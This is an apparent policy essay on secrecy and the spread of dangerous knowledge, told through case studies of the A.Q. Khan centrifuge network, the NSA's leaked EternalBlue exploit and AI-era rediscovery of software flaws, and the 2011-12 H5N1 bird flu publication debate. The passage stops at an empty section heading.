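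Making bomb material is the hardest step in building a nuclear weapon, according to *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008). Centrifuges made it easier to do in secret, because they use little energy and a small plant is hard to detect. In February 1960 an American atomic energy official warned the State Department that the method could put bomb material within reach of as many as 20 to 30 foreign countries, according to records published by the Wilson Center. The United States began restricting the technology that year, but it had already spread there from the Soviet Union, where the engineer Gernot Zippe had worked on centrifuges. American agents intercepted Zippe after his release in 1956, and he eventually agreed to repeat the work at the University of Virginia. Wood and colleagues say that this led to a new generation of centrifuges in the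 United States, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands.

### The theft from Urenco

Those three European countries founded a consortium called Urenco in 1971 to enrich uranium for civilian reactors. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for FDO, a Dutch laboratory with a contract to help develop Urenco's centrifuges. In 1974 the job gave him access to classified documents. He also visited Urenco's plant at Almelo, where security was lax. The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how* describes a snack shop inside the centrifuge building and workers without full clearance regularly passing through. Khan's colleagues often saw him walking around with a notebook and did not find it suspicious.

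Frits Veerman, a photographer at FDO and a colleague of Khan's, became suspicious when he noticed that Khan kept asking for information and had sensitive material at home. He reported this, but nobody acted on it, and Veerman lost his job. The Dutch Whistleblowers Authority recognised his actions in 2020, some 40 years later.

Khan left the Netherlands at the end of 1975 and soon became director of Pakistan's secret enrichment project at Kahuta, near Islamabad. *A review of Nuclear Black Markets* (Mian 2007) recounts that in 1979 the Washington Post named him and reported that he had left with "lists of subcontractors and probably blueprints for the plant". Secrecy had kept Urenco's designs from the public, but it did little to stop Khan, who worked with them, and it also confined Veerman's warning to people who did not want to pursue it. Khan traded in nuclear technology for more than 20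 years after the Post's article, so publicity was not enough without a government willing to act on it.

Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, had launched the weapons programme in 1972. The Nation's *Pakistan’s Bomb* says that it made almost no progress before Khan arrived. The political scientist Alexander Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, doubts that the stolen plans saved much time. They were incomplete and inaccurate, and described a machine that Urenco had already abandoned. To use them, Pakistan dropped a simpler centrifuge and had to change all its enrichment plans. Montgomery cites an estimate from the nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp's *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that Pakistan took six years to complete its design, while countries developing their own simple centrifuges took two years on average.

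That comparison may understate how much the plans helped, since some of those countries had far more industry than Pakistan, which might have been slow with any design. The lists of subcontractors may have mattered as much as the drawings, because Pakistan learned from them which firms could make the parts.

### Three customers

Pakistan could not buy enrichment equipment openly, so Khan built a chain of foreign suppliers and middlemen to get around export controls. He later used the same chain to sell enrichment equipment. By the time of the Libyan deals, the network was ordering parts from workshops in one country and shipping them through another. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), a report on Libya by the United Nations' nuclear inspectors, lists 13 countries where the network had parts made or shipped, including Germany, Switzerland, Malaysia, South Africa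 and the United Arab Emirates.

Iran seems to have become the first major customer in 1987. According to Montgomery, it received drawings and parts, some of which were used or broken. The Iranians recognised that the design was poor but persisted with it, and they could not test a centrifuge based on a new design until 2009. By 2014 Iran had 19,000 centrifuges, according to *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* by Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA.

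**Libya** bought more from the network than any other customer but achieved the least with it. Khan first offered to sell it centrifuge technology in January 1984, but Libya declined after a senior official judged the project too demanding for the country. Libya received some drawings and components under a 1991 deal, but the Libyans told the IAEA that these were not worth what they had paid. UN sanctions followed in 1992, and much of the equipment Libya had ordered stayed in storage in Dubai. Iranian scientists later told inspectors that they had seen this equipment and received some of it.

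Libya tried again in 1995. Two years later the network delivered 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for another 200. The Libyans got a single machine to work by October 2000 and started to link others into cascades, the groups of connected machines that enrichment requires. They had not finished any cascades by April 2002, when they moved the equipment for security reasons. Meanwhile, they had ordered 10,000 centrifuges of a more advanced model. Large shipments of parts began to arrive in December 2002, but they included no rotating parts.

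In late 2001 or early 2002, the network also sold Libya documents on how to design and make a nuclear weapon. The Los Angeles Times (2004) describes them as old Chinese designs. IAEA inspectors found no sign that Libya had worked from them, and judged that it could not have made the components. Libya said it had never enriched any uranium, and the inspectors found nothing to contradict this, although they could not fully reconstruct a programme that had run in secret for two decades.

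**North Korea** did much better. Montgomery writes that it chose the superior of two Pakistani designs and was probably making the parts itself by 2009. Its first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium, so the network did not bring that test forward, but the centrifuges have no doubt added to the country's nuclear stockpile. Khan has admitted selling enrichment technology to North Korea, which denies having bought any.

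### Intelligence services watch and wait

American and British intelligence agencies had infiltrated the network before they moved against it. They knew by 2000 that Khan was shipping technology to Libya, but let the trade continue while they learned more. In October 2003 they had the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, stopped and searched in Italy. Montgomery says they could do this because they had tracked the parts from the factory.

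The case for waiting is that an early arrest would have removed one supplier and warned the rest. Because Khan's customers used the same parts, the agencies could also learn something about the other programmes from each shipment. In December 2003 Libya announced that it was giving up its weapons programme and let inspectors in, which exposed the network.

But watching in secret let the network keep selling. The Los Angeles Times' *A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout* reports that the network sold weapon plans at least 18 months after the two countries' agencies had concluded that Khan was running a smuggling ring and identified Libya as a suspected customer. The agencies also missed a second container of advanced centrifuge parts on the *BBC China*, IAEA officials told the Arms Control Association, an American research group.

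Earlier publicity might have prevented the sale of the weapon plans, though that depends on whether Pakistan would have acted. It might equally have sent the middlemen into hiding with their copies. Telling the IAEA in confidence would have been a compromise, but it would have increased the number of people who could leak the information. Nobody outside the agencies was in a position to object at the time, and outsiders still can't settle which choice was better, because only the agencies know what they would have lost by acting sooner.

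### How much the Pakistani state knew

Pakistan arrested Khan in early 2004, and he confessed in public to selling nuclear technology. The government said he had acted for personal gain, without the knowledge of his military or civilian superiors. It put him under house arrest and did not let foreign investigators question him directly.

The government had been slow to admit even this much. According to the Arms Control Association, its first responses ranged from assurances that Pakistan's weapons were secure to a claim that there was no "smoking gun". In December 2003 a Foreign Ministry spokesman said that the state had never authorised any transfers but that individuals might have been involved. Libya's disclosures finally forced a two-month investigation. Khan had apparently written to his Iranian clients, urging them to destroy some facilities and tell inspectors that their Pakistani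 contacts were dead.

Those letters suggest that Khan was hiding something, but they don't show from whom. He may have been protecting himself from his own government, or protecting both himself and the government from the IAEA. There are reasons to doubt that he worked alone. He ran a top-secret state laboratory in a country whose politics the army dominated, and his trade lasted almost two decades. Someone in authority could be expected to notice centrifuges leaving the country.

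On the other hand, Montgomery describes little or no oversight of Khan. The state had given him money and freedom to smuggle equipment in, so secret payments and shipments were a normal part of his job. Officials who asked about them might have exposed a programme they were supposed to protect. Khan was also a national hero. At Carnegie Council's *Shopping for Bombs* (2006), an event on the journalist Gordon Corera's book about the network, the host noted that Pakistanis revered him as the "father of the bomb", while people in the West knew him as the leading black-market dealer in nuclear technology.

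In 2005 Pakistan gave the IAEA centrifuge components to test, which helped confirm Libya's claim that traces of enriched uranium on its equipment had come from abroad. But without free access to Khan, nobody could check his account of who had approved the sales, and the evidence does not rule out that some officials knew of some deals.

The answer affects what kind of misuse this was. If Khan deceived his superiors, he was an insider, and closer supervision could have stopped him. If they approved the sales, the people in control were at fault, and internal supervision would not have stopped the sales. Secrecy protected the seller in either case.

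### Countries that built their own

Kemp argues that the Khan case is an exception, although it makes it seem that centrifuges spread because someone stole the plans and that better security at Almelo would have contained them. His study covers the history of centrifuge development in some 20 countries and draws on formerly secret American and British government assessments. In a *3 Questions* interview with MIT News, he adds that he and his colleagues spoke to technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He concludes that technology stopped being a barrier during the 1970s and 1980s, and that nearly any state could now build basic centrifuges without foreign help or controlled imports.

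Accounts of Kemp's count differ slightly, but both come to about two-thirds. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that, out of 21 programmes Kemp examined, 14 countries acquired centrifuges with few people and minimal technical resources. Jenkins says that 13 of 20 acquired them without outside help.

Some of the teams were tiny. Australia's began in the 1960s with a chemical engineer and a mechanical engineer, and had no more than six researchers in its first three years. Former Brazilian officials and staff remember an early team of ten to twenty people. Italy and Sweden also developed centrifuges independently. None of these four countries built nuclear weapons.

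American analysts had expected something like this. In the 1960s the contractor Union Carbide estimated how long different kinds of country would need before they could make bomb-grade uranium or a weapon with centrifuges. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, the estimates were about five years for a highly industrial country such as Sweden, six and a half for an intermediate one such as Brazil, and eight for a non-industrial one such as Egypt. Non-industrial countries would need an industrial country's help and would have difficulty keeping the plant completely secret.

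If Kemp is right, secrecy and export controls can at most delay a determined state. He wants governments to pay more attention to why states want the bomb, such as fear of attack or a desire for status, but he would still keep the controls. According to Jenkins, Kemp accepts that they make the work harder by forcing states to develop centrifuges themselves and spend time fixing problems. The controls also restrict access to high-performance centrifuges and, Nextgov reports, to other ways of making bomb material.

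The weakness of this evidence is that many of the independent builders had good universities and industry, and most did not want a bomb badly enough to make one. The states that caused most alarm relied on foreign suppliers. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a presentation on illicit procurement, reports that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea did this because they could not make centrifuges on their own. Iraq began its programme in 1987, working at first from an old, unclassified American design. By early 1988 it was having trouble making the parts and running test machines, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*. It then turned to German firms and engineers.

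A state that bought centrifuge technology might still have been able to develop it alone. Montgomery thinks Khan's customers wanted a short cut partly because they lacked confidence in their own industry, but that does not mean they lacked the ability. North Korea bought a design and was soon making the parts itself. Libya's failure is stronger evidence that some buyers could not have managed alone, and Kemp accepts it. He told MIT News that a state must know how to run a research programme, and that Libya and possibly Iraq fell short because of their own politics, bureaucracy and culture.

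### What the drawings left out

Montgomery bases his reply to fears about the spread of technology on that difficulty. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people have but cannot put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle. Khan's drawings gave a centrifuge's dimensions but not the designers' reasons for them, so engineers elsewhere could not easily tell which details they could safely change. In a complex machine, mistakes are easy to make and hard to trace. Drawings are also made for people who have the original makers' factories, materials and skilled staff.

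Organisation can matter even when an expert is present. A foreign specialist worked with Libyan technicians on centrifuges from the early 1980s until 1992, yet Libya told the IAEA that they never produced one that ran. Montgomery says that rivalry between the uranium and plutonium programmes did damage in Pakistan. Khan said that Iran and Libya had lacked trained people and infrastructure, but he was accused of spreading the bomb and had good reason to play down what his goods could do.

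Montgomery calls the net effect of the spread of centrifuges "a nonproliferation success", because the stolen design slowed its users down and their orders for the same recognisable parts exposed them. Knowledge of the equipment also helped saboteurs attack Iran's enrichment plant with the Stuxnet computer virus. The argument is persuasive for Libya, but harder to accept for the others. Pakistan has the bomb, North Korea has more bombs than it otherwise would, and Iran's 19,000 centrifuges preoccupied the major powers in 2014. There is also some doubt about how little know-how came with the drawings. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Nuclear Watch Pakistan* reports persistent rumours that Khan's laboratory passed tacit knowledge to all three customers.

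Montgomery's argument also relies on Kemp's figures. Khan's plans look like a detour only if a country could have built a simpler machine in about two years, and in that case lacking Urenco's secrets was not what kept it from a bomb. The two scholars mainly disagree about how many of the states that want nuclear weapons could organise such an effort. Twenty national histories are too few to settle that, because the countries' budgets and determination varied.

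The history of centrifuge technology suggests that the number of holders alone is a poor guide to the danger. Most countries with centrifuges neither built bombs nor ran a black market. Khan's laboratory did most of the known damage because it was both secret and badly supervised. Spreading the technology to more countries would have given his customers other possible suppliers, and it is hard to see what harm it would have prevented.

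The inspectors who investigated Libya also found that much of the network's sensitive information, including material on weapon design, was in electronic form, and that some members had documents more up to date than a related one found in Iran. Anyone can copy such files in moments, but a buyer still has to build the machines and learn to run them. A stolen AI model would be much easier to use, because a thief with enough chips could run it without knowing how its developers had trained it.

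## EternalBlue and the secret stockpiling of software exploits

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, usually to get into someone else's computer. Unlike a stolen centrifuge design, it is ready to use as soon as a thief copies it. In 2017, two attacks did billions of dollars of damage worldwide using EternalBlue, an exploit that security researchers attribute to the US National Security Agency (NSA).

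### Reporting a flaw or keeping it

Intelligence agencies look for zero-day vulnerabilities to get into the phones and computers of the people they spy on. An agency that finds one can tell the software's maker or keep the flaw for its own operations. It can't do both for long, because once the maker issues a fix, the agency's targets can install it too. If the agency stays silent, everyone who uses the software remains exposed, including the citizens the agency is supposed to protect.

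The risk of keeping a flaw secret depends partly on whether anyone else will find it, which the agency cannot directly know. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) point out in *Taking Stock* that the chance of another discovery grows every day. They also note that malicious buyers will almost always pay more for a flaw than the software's maker will, so a second finder, too, has a reason not to report it.

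### From a secret tool to two worldwide attacks

Former officials told the Washington Post in 2017 that the NSA had used EternalBlue, a Microsoft Windows exploit, for more than five years. They said the agency warned Microsoft after learning that someone had stolen it. Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017. On 14 April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers, which had been releasing the agency's tools since the previous summer, published EternalBlue online. Nobody has publicly established who the group's members were or how they got the tools.

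WannaCry appeared on 12 May. It locked the files on a computer, demanded a ransom and used EternalBlue to spread to other machines. It infected an estimated 200,000 to 300,000 computers in some 150 countries and caused damage estimated at anywhere from hundreds of millions of dollars to several billion. It disrupted about a third of the National Health Service's trusts in England, forcing hospitals to cancel appointments. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, halted the outbreak the same day by registering a web address that the program checked before it ran. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea.

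NotPetya followed on 27 June. The attackers planted it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread through company networks. It also demanded a ransom, but paying was useless because the program had no working way to restore the files. Microsoft detected it on more than 12,500 machines in Ukraine and then in 64 other countries. The full number must be much higher, since the shipping company Maersk alone had to reinstall about 45,000 computers. The White House estimated the total damage at $10 billion. The United States, Britain and several allies blamed the Russian military.

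### How much of the damage came from secrecy

EternalBlue was no longer a zero-day exploit when WannaCry and NotPetya used it. Microsoft had released a fix 59 days before WannaCry and 105 days before NotPetya. Britain's National Audit Office found that every health service organisation infected by WannaCry had been running unpatched or unsupported Windows systems. Microsoft offered a free fix for one of the unsupported systems, Windows XP, only after the WannaCry attack had begun.

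Installing the fix in time would have prevented most of WannaCry's damage, but less of NotPetya's. NotPetya also collected passwords from the computers it infected and used them to log in to others, so it could spread from a single unpatched machine to patched ones on the same network.

If the NSA had reported the flaw when it found it, computer owners would have had years to install the fix instead of two months, and many would have replaced their old machines in the meantime. The agency would also have had less reason to develop a reliable exploit, which the attackers then got without having to develop it themselves. But attackers can study a fix to find the flaw, so an earlier fix might have led to an earlier attack on people who were slow to install it. These effects overlap too much for anyone to tell how much of the damage came from the agency's secrecy and how much from the victims'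 neglect. *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* (Herr and Schneier, 2017), written within weeks of NotPetya, treats both as part of the problem, since criminals can use the same flaws as the government if those flaws go unpatched.

The NSA limited the harm by warning Microsoft, which it could do without telling the public that it had held the exploit. The warning depended on the agency noticing the theft.

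The intelligence the agency collected with EternalBlue over those five years may have been very valuable, but outsiders cannot weigh it against the damage because the agency has kept it secret.

### How long a secret flaw lasts

Two studies published in 2017 tried to measure the risk that someone else finds a secret flaw. One of them, Ablon and Bogart's RAND Corporation report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, drew on a private collection of about 200 zero-day exploits covering 2002 to 2016. About 40% of the vulnerabilities were still not public, according to Threatpost. On average, 6.9 years passed between a flaw's private discovery and its public disclosure.

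The Intercept (2017) reports that about a quarter of the exploits lasted less than 18 months and another quarter lasted a decade or longer. Ablon and Bogart found nothing that predicted how long an exploit would last. Makers did not fix severe flaws any sooner than minor ones, and flaws in widely available programs did not have shorter lives.

Other people rarely found the same flaws. CyberScoop reports that someone else had discovered 0.87% of them after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years. The RAND researchers concluded that disclosing a flaw may give people only modest protection, and that stockpiling may be reasonable for an organisation that wants both to defend its own systems and to get into others'.

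A low rediscovery rate for each flaw can still add up to a high risk for a stockpile. If an agency holds 20 flaws and each has an independent 5.7% chance of being rediscovered within a year, the chance that someone else finds at least one of them in that year is 69%.

Herr and colleagues examined public records of more than 2,600 flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They found that 12.7% of the flaws had been reported by two different parties, compared with 1% to 9% in earlier research. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android.

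Those figures correct an error in the first version of the paper, in which the team mistakenly counted some reports that Google's testing software generated automatically and some repeat reports by the same person. In that version, Herr and colleagues also suggested that rediscovery of flaws held by the US government might account for up to a third of the zero-day vulnerabilities detected in use each year. The summary of the revised version omits this estimate, and the team cut a thought experiment about software flaws held by intelligence agencies.

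The two studies differ more than the figures of 5.7% and 12.7% suggest. More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome came within a month of the first report, so at least 6.5% of Chrome's flaws had a second finder within a month. RAND's figure after three months was 0.87%.

Much of the gap probably comes from differences between the flaws in each sample. Herr's team studied flaws that people had reported to makers, sometimes for a reward, in a few products that many researchers search at the same time. Some of those flaws must have been easy to find. The RAND collection contained only flaws that specialists had turned into working exploits, and these may have been harder to spot.

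The studies also counted different kinds of second finder. Ablon has cautioned that RAND compared private data with public data, and that comparing several private collections would be ideal. RAND could not have known if a foreign agency had found one of the flaws and kept quiet. Herr's team could not detect finders who kept quiet either, and the period for a second discovery normally ended when the software's maker fixed the flaw.

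RAND's collection looks more like an agency's stockpile, so its rates are probably the better starting point for judging one, but they are minimums. The Shadow Brokers' leak allows a small check against actual NSA exploits. Someone else had already used one of the five serious vulnerabilities in the leak, and the software's maker had patched it. Herr and colleagues warn against relying on the resulting 20% because nobody outside the NSA knows what share of its stockpile leaked.

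Neither study measured theft. The Shadow Brokers had the finished EternalBlue exploit, so they did not need to rediscover the flaw behind it. An agency that kept a flaw secret because of RAND's 5.7% rediscovery rate would have overlooked the risk of theft, which led to WannaCry.

### The American disclosure process

US officials use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a software flaw. The White House published the process's charter in November 2017, seven months after the EternalBlue leak. Under the charter, a board weighs the flaw's value for spying and law enforcement against the danger to people who use the software, including how likely others are to find the flaw. Board members come from about ten departments and agencies, including Commerce and the Treasury, which have little use for exploits, and they vote if they cannot agree.

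Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* recounts how security specialists Dave Aitel and Matt Tait argued that such a board is "ill-equipped" to resolve questions that are both technical and operational. Disclosing a flaw can waste the work an agency put into the exploit and accidentally reveal how the agency operates. The article adds that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, even a board acting in good faith would rarely vote to disclose anything from the NSA's stockpile.

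Herr drew the opposite lesson from his team's higher rate. He told CyberScoop that agencies should keep fewer flaws or face more aggressive scrutiny when they keep any.

The process has weaknesses whichever rate is right. The NSA runs the board's secretariat although it is one of the main users of exploits. The charter also exempts flaws covered by agreements with foreign or private partners, so a company that sells the government an exploit can make secrecy a condition of the sale. The board is still a check on a single agency's judgement, but the public cannot verify its decisions.

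### The executive who sold eight exploits

Peter Williams, an Australian, was general manager of Trenchant, an exploit developer owned by the American defence contractor L3Harris. Trenchant sold its tools only to the US government and select allies. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, Williams used his access to the company's secure network to steal at least eight exploit components between April 2022 and August 2025. He sold them to a Russian broker under contracts worth up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, of which he received $1.3 million. The contracts provided for further payments if he supported the tools after the sale.

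Williams kept dealing with the broker even after the FBI interviewed him about the theft. He pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of stealing trade secrets, and in February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison. The U.S. Department of Justice put his employer's loss at $35 million, about 27 times what he was paid. The judge noted that Williams had acknowledged harming the U.S. and Australian intelligence communities.

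The broker was Operation Zero, which says it sells only to customers outside NATO countries, according to The Hacker News' *Defense Contractor Employee Jailed for Selling 8 Zero-Days to Russian Broker* (2026). The Justice Department says the firm's clients include the Russian government. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on the firm and said it had resold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user", according to Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm said to have stolen and sold US cyber* (2026).

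Much less is known about the harm to the tools' targets. Prosecutors wrote that buyers could have used the tools for anything from ransomware to military operations, and the US attorney said they would have given Russia access to millions of devices. These statements describe possible harm, and they came from people seeking a long prison sentence. The authorities have not said publicly what the exploits were, so people who use the affected products can't tell whether they were ever at risk or whether the makers have since fixed the flaws.

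Trenchant had tried to limit its tools to a few trusted customers, but this did not stop the man in charge from stealing them. Adding suppliers would have put more people in his position. Telling the software makers about the flaws would have destroyed the value of the stolen tools, but also the company's product. The remedies most compatible with its business were closer supervision of senior staff and perhaps a faster response once the FBI had suspicions.

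Another exploit kit, Coruna, also changed hands, though no one is known to have confessed to passing it on. Help Net Security's *Coruna* reports that Google's threat researchers found the set of 23 iPhone exploits went from a commercial surveillance operation to state-linked spies and then to criminals seeking money. Two or three cases cannot establish how often secret exploits leak, but they suggest that an agency deciding which exploits to keep secret should not treat a leak as too unlikely to consider.

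### Rediscovery by AI in 2026

Several companies that use AI models to find software flaws say such models have made independent discovery more likely. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for zero-day vulnerabilities, now finds several a week in products where it once found a few a year. Writing for the team in *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) says AI has raised the risk that several parties, including malicious ones, will find the same flaw.

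Anthropic gave the same reason in November 2026 for cutting the time software makers have to fix serious flaws before it publishes them. The deadline will drop from 90 days to 30 in January 2027, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. Project Zero will move to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. In a post quoted by ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure*, Anthropic wrote that it was seeing "a higher rate of vulnerability rediscovery", but it gave no figure.

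Individual cases also show different people finding the same or similar flaws. In 2026 the security firm Calif used an OpenAI model to find a flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, and another firm, Wiz, found it independently, according to Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response* (2026). The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes two more cases. The security analyst Himanshu Anand reported a flaw in an online shop and learned that he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. The finder of a Linux flaw had agreed with distributors to keep it quiet for five days, but others found and published the same class of flaw within hours.

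These stories don't show how often flaws are rediscovered, because people are more likely to write about a striking coincidence than about a flaw that only one person found. Rediscovery also happened before AI. In 2014, two teams found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other after it had gone unnoticed for years. Measuring a rate comparable with those of 2017 would require counting all reported flaws, including those found only once.

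Google's data on attacks give some reason to doubt that attackers are rediscovering secret flaws on a large scale. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that the number of flaws disclosed each month roughly doubled between January and August 2026, from 5,045 to 10,740, but that attackers exploited an average of 11 zero-day vulnerabilities a month, up from eight in 2025. Large-scale rediscovery might have caused a bigger rise in exploitation. However, the figures cover only attacks that somebody noticed, and a skilled attacker with a secret flaw tries to avoid notice.

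No measured rate is available for faster rediscovery, but a hypothetical one shows how much it would matter. If the yearly risk is constant, a flaw has an 84% chance of staying undiscovered by others for three years at RAND's rate of 5.7% a year, but only a 34% chance at a hypothetical 30%. An agency with good AI tools could also replace a disclosed flaw more easily, so it would lose less by disclosing each one.

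There are two complications. First, rediscovery depends on other people having tools about as good as the finder's. Someone with sole use of a much stronger model could keep flaws secret for longer. This is one reason it matters who can use models such as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted to chosen partners because of its ability to find flaws. Second, disclosure has become riskier for people who are slow to install fixes. WannaCry's victims had 59 days between the fix and the attack, but Anand used an AI model to turn a published fix into a working exploit in 30 minutes, and Silvanovich now treats the delay between a fix and an attack as roughly zero. Google's researchers think most of the growth in exploitation in 2026 came from flaws that were already public.

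That is an argument for faster repairs, but makers may struggle to deliver them. Hutchins, who halted WannaCry, warned that software maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up" under Project Zero's shorter deadlines. Silvanovich replied that volunteer-run projects had taken no more than 30 days to fix each flaw her team reported to them in 2026, except one that took 31.

The US government has also set up a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, to which companies can voluntarily report flaws found by AI. The Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Department of War jointly manage it, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. The NSA is part of the Department of War, so companies may want assurance that the government will pass on the flaws they report to be fixed and not keep them for spying. The clearinghouse also identifies duplicate reports.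 If its managers published the number of duplicates for each product, researchers could calculate a rediscovery rate for flaws found by AI.

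## The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012, and how transparency can raise risk

Software makers can usually fix a flaw once someone reports it, but biologists who learn how to make a virus more dangerous can't count on a similar fix. H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. By 2011, two research teams had altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Both teams wanted to publish, and scientists, officials and journal editors argued for months about whether they should.

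### Two experiments and a request for redaction

People mostly caught H5N1 from infected birds and rarely passed it on. Scientists worried that it might evolve to spread easily between people without becoming less deadly. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin-Madison each looked for the genetic changes that would let H5N1 spread among mammals. According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, the aim was to help health officials watch for those changes in wild viruses. Both teams used ferrets, a common stand-in for people in flu research, and had funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

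Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* reports that he called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". His team had sent its paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka's had sent one to *Nature*. US officials asked for a review of both papers from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the government on research others could misuse. Epstein (2025) notes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the board had no legal power to block or change the papers.

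In December the board recommended that the journals publish the main findings but leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. The vote was unanimous, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. Scientists and health officials with a legitimate need would get the details privately. The experiments had shown for the first time that H5N1 could adapt to spread among mammals, and the board wanted governments to know this so that they could prepare for a natural pandemic. But its members feared that full instructions would help a person, organisation or government make such a virus on purpose.

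In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues defended the research but agreed to pause experiments that might help H5N1 spread among mammals. They planned to pause for 60 days while the public debate went on, but did not lift the moratorium until a year later.

### Why the board changed its mind

The World Health Organization held a meeting on the papers in Geneva in February 2012. According to *One Study, Two Paths*, the meeting led to a letter in which 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The experts in Geneva also concluded that nobody could quickly set up a system for sharing the details with selected people. CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012) mentions American and Dutch export rules among the obstacles. Meanwhile, the two teams had supplied more data and revised their papers.

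The board met again on 29 and 30 March. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 in favour of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's revised paper once he had made some scientific clarifications.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on each side. The majority thought the revised papers would not help anyone do harm in the near future, because the altered viruses did not seem to be both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They expected the results to help health officials judge which strains in birds were most worrying and which vaccines to stockpile. They also feared that other countries would see the United States as holding back useful health information and cooperate less in preparing for a pandemic.

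The six dissenters thought Fouchier's data showed that his altered viruses did spread between ferrets and seemed as harmful as the original strain, so the paper would directly help someone who wanted to misuse it. They also expected less benefit from publication. Viruses in nature might evolve differently, so watching for the laboratory changes could distract officials from more important ones, and existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible flu before it spread.

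Most of this disagreement was about facts, such as how dangerous the virus was and how soon anyone could use the results. Even the majority said that Fouchier's paper should not include any additional information that would let someone build a virus both highly pathogenic and airborne between mammals. Michael Osterholm, one of the dissenters, wrote in a leaked letter that Fouchier had told the board about a further result that was not in the paper. Osterholm thought the board had only postponed the problem until the next manuscript.

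The new data may not have been the only reason members changed their minds. Osterholm accused US officials of choosing the agenda and speakers to get the board to reverse itself. According to *One Study, Two Paths*, another member, Ken Berns, said redaction had proved unworkable because there was no good international way to pass on the details and no agency would take on the job. The board had also heard a classified briefing and seen unpublished data on the virus's spread, so outsiders could not fully check its reasoning.

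*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's later that year. Nobody is known to have used either in an attack. This is weak evidence that publication was safe, because a government or group using the papers to develop a weapon would hide it, as the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme.

### Deciding before the experiment

By the time the board saw the papers, the viruses existed and Fouchier had told a conference about them. The board said that funders and institutions should identify such problems early in the research, not when a manuscript is ready to publish. On 29 March 2012, the first day of the board's second meeting on the papers, the US government issued a policy similar to that advice. It required agencies to give extra scrutiny to proposals involving any of 15 dangerous pathogens or toxins if the work was likely to have one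 of seven effects, such as making a pathogen spread more easily. Epstein points out that the policy would have flagged both bird flu studies at the proposal stage.

In 2013 the Department of Health and Human Services added stricter conditions for experiments that might make H5N1 spread through the air between mammals. Among other things, researchers had to show that the virus could arise naturally, that no safer method could answer the question, and that they expected to share the results broadly. White House guidance in 2017 for a wider class of pathogens changed the last condition. Researchers now had to expect their results to be "responsibly communicated", because broad sharing might sometimes make misuse more likely. The new wording left room for the kind of redaction the board had first recommended in 2011.

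The department evaluated only four proposals in seven years under the review that followed from this guidance. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of the 361 who answered the question said their institutions did research that might create pathogens of the kind the policy covered. Epstein concludes that either the respondents misunderstood the definition or most of the research was escaping review.

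In July 2026 the government went further and banned federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which broadly means experiments that could give a biological agent harmful new properties with serious consequences for society. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls this the first explicit prohibition of its kind. The policy covers any biological agent, not just those on a list, and institutions that break the rules can lose eligibility for federal funding for up to five years, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the policy and reads it as ruling out experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

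Some infectious disease experts object that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports their concerns and says the policy was due to take effect in mid-November 2026. If nobody does an experiment, there is no result to publish, leak or steal. But an American funding ban does not bind scientists paid by other governments, and health officials lose whatever they would have learned from the research.

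### How publication can help an attacker

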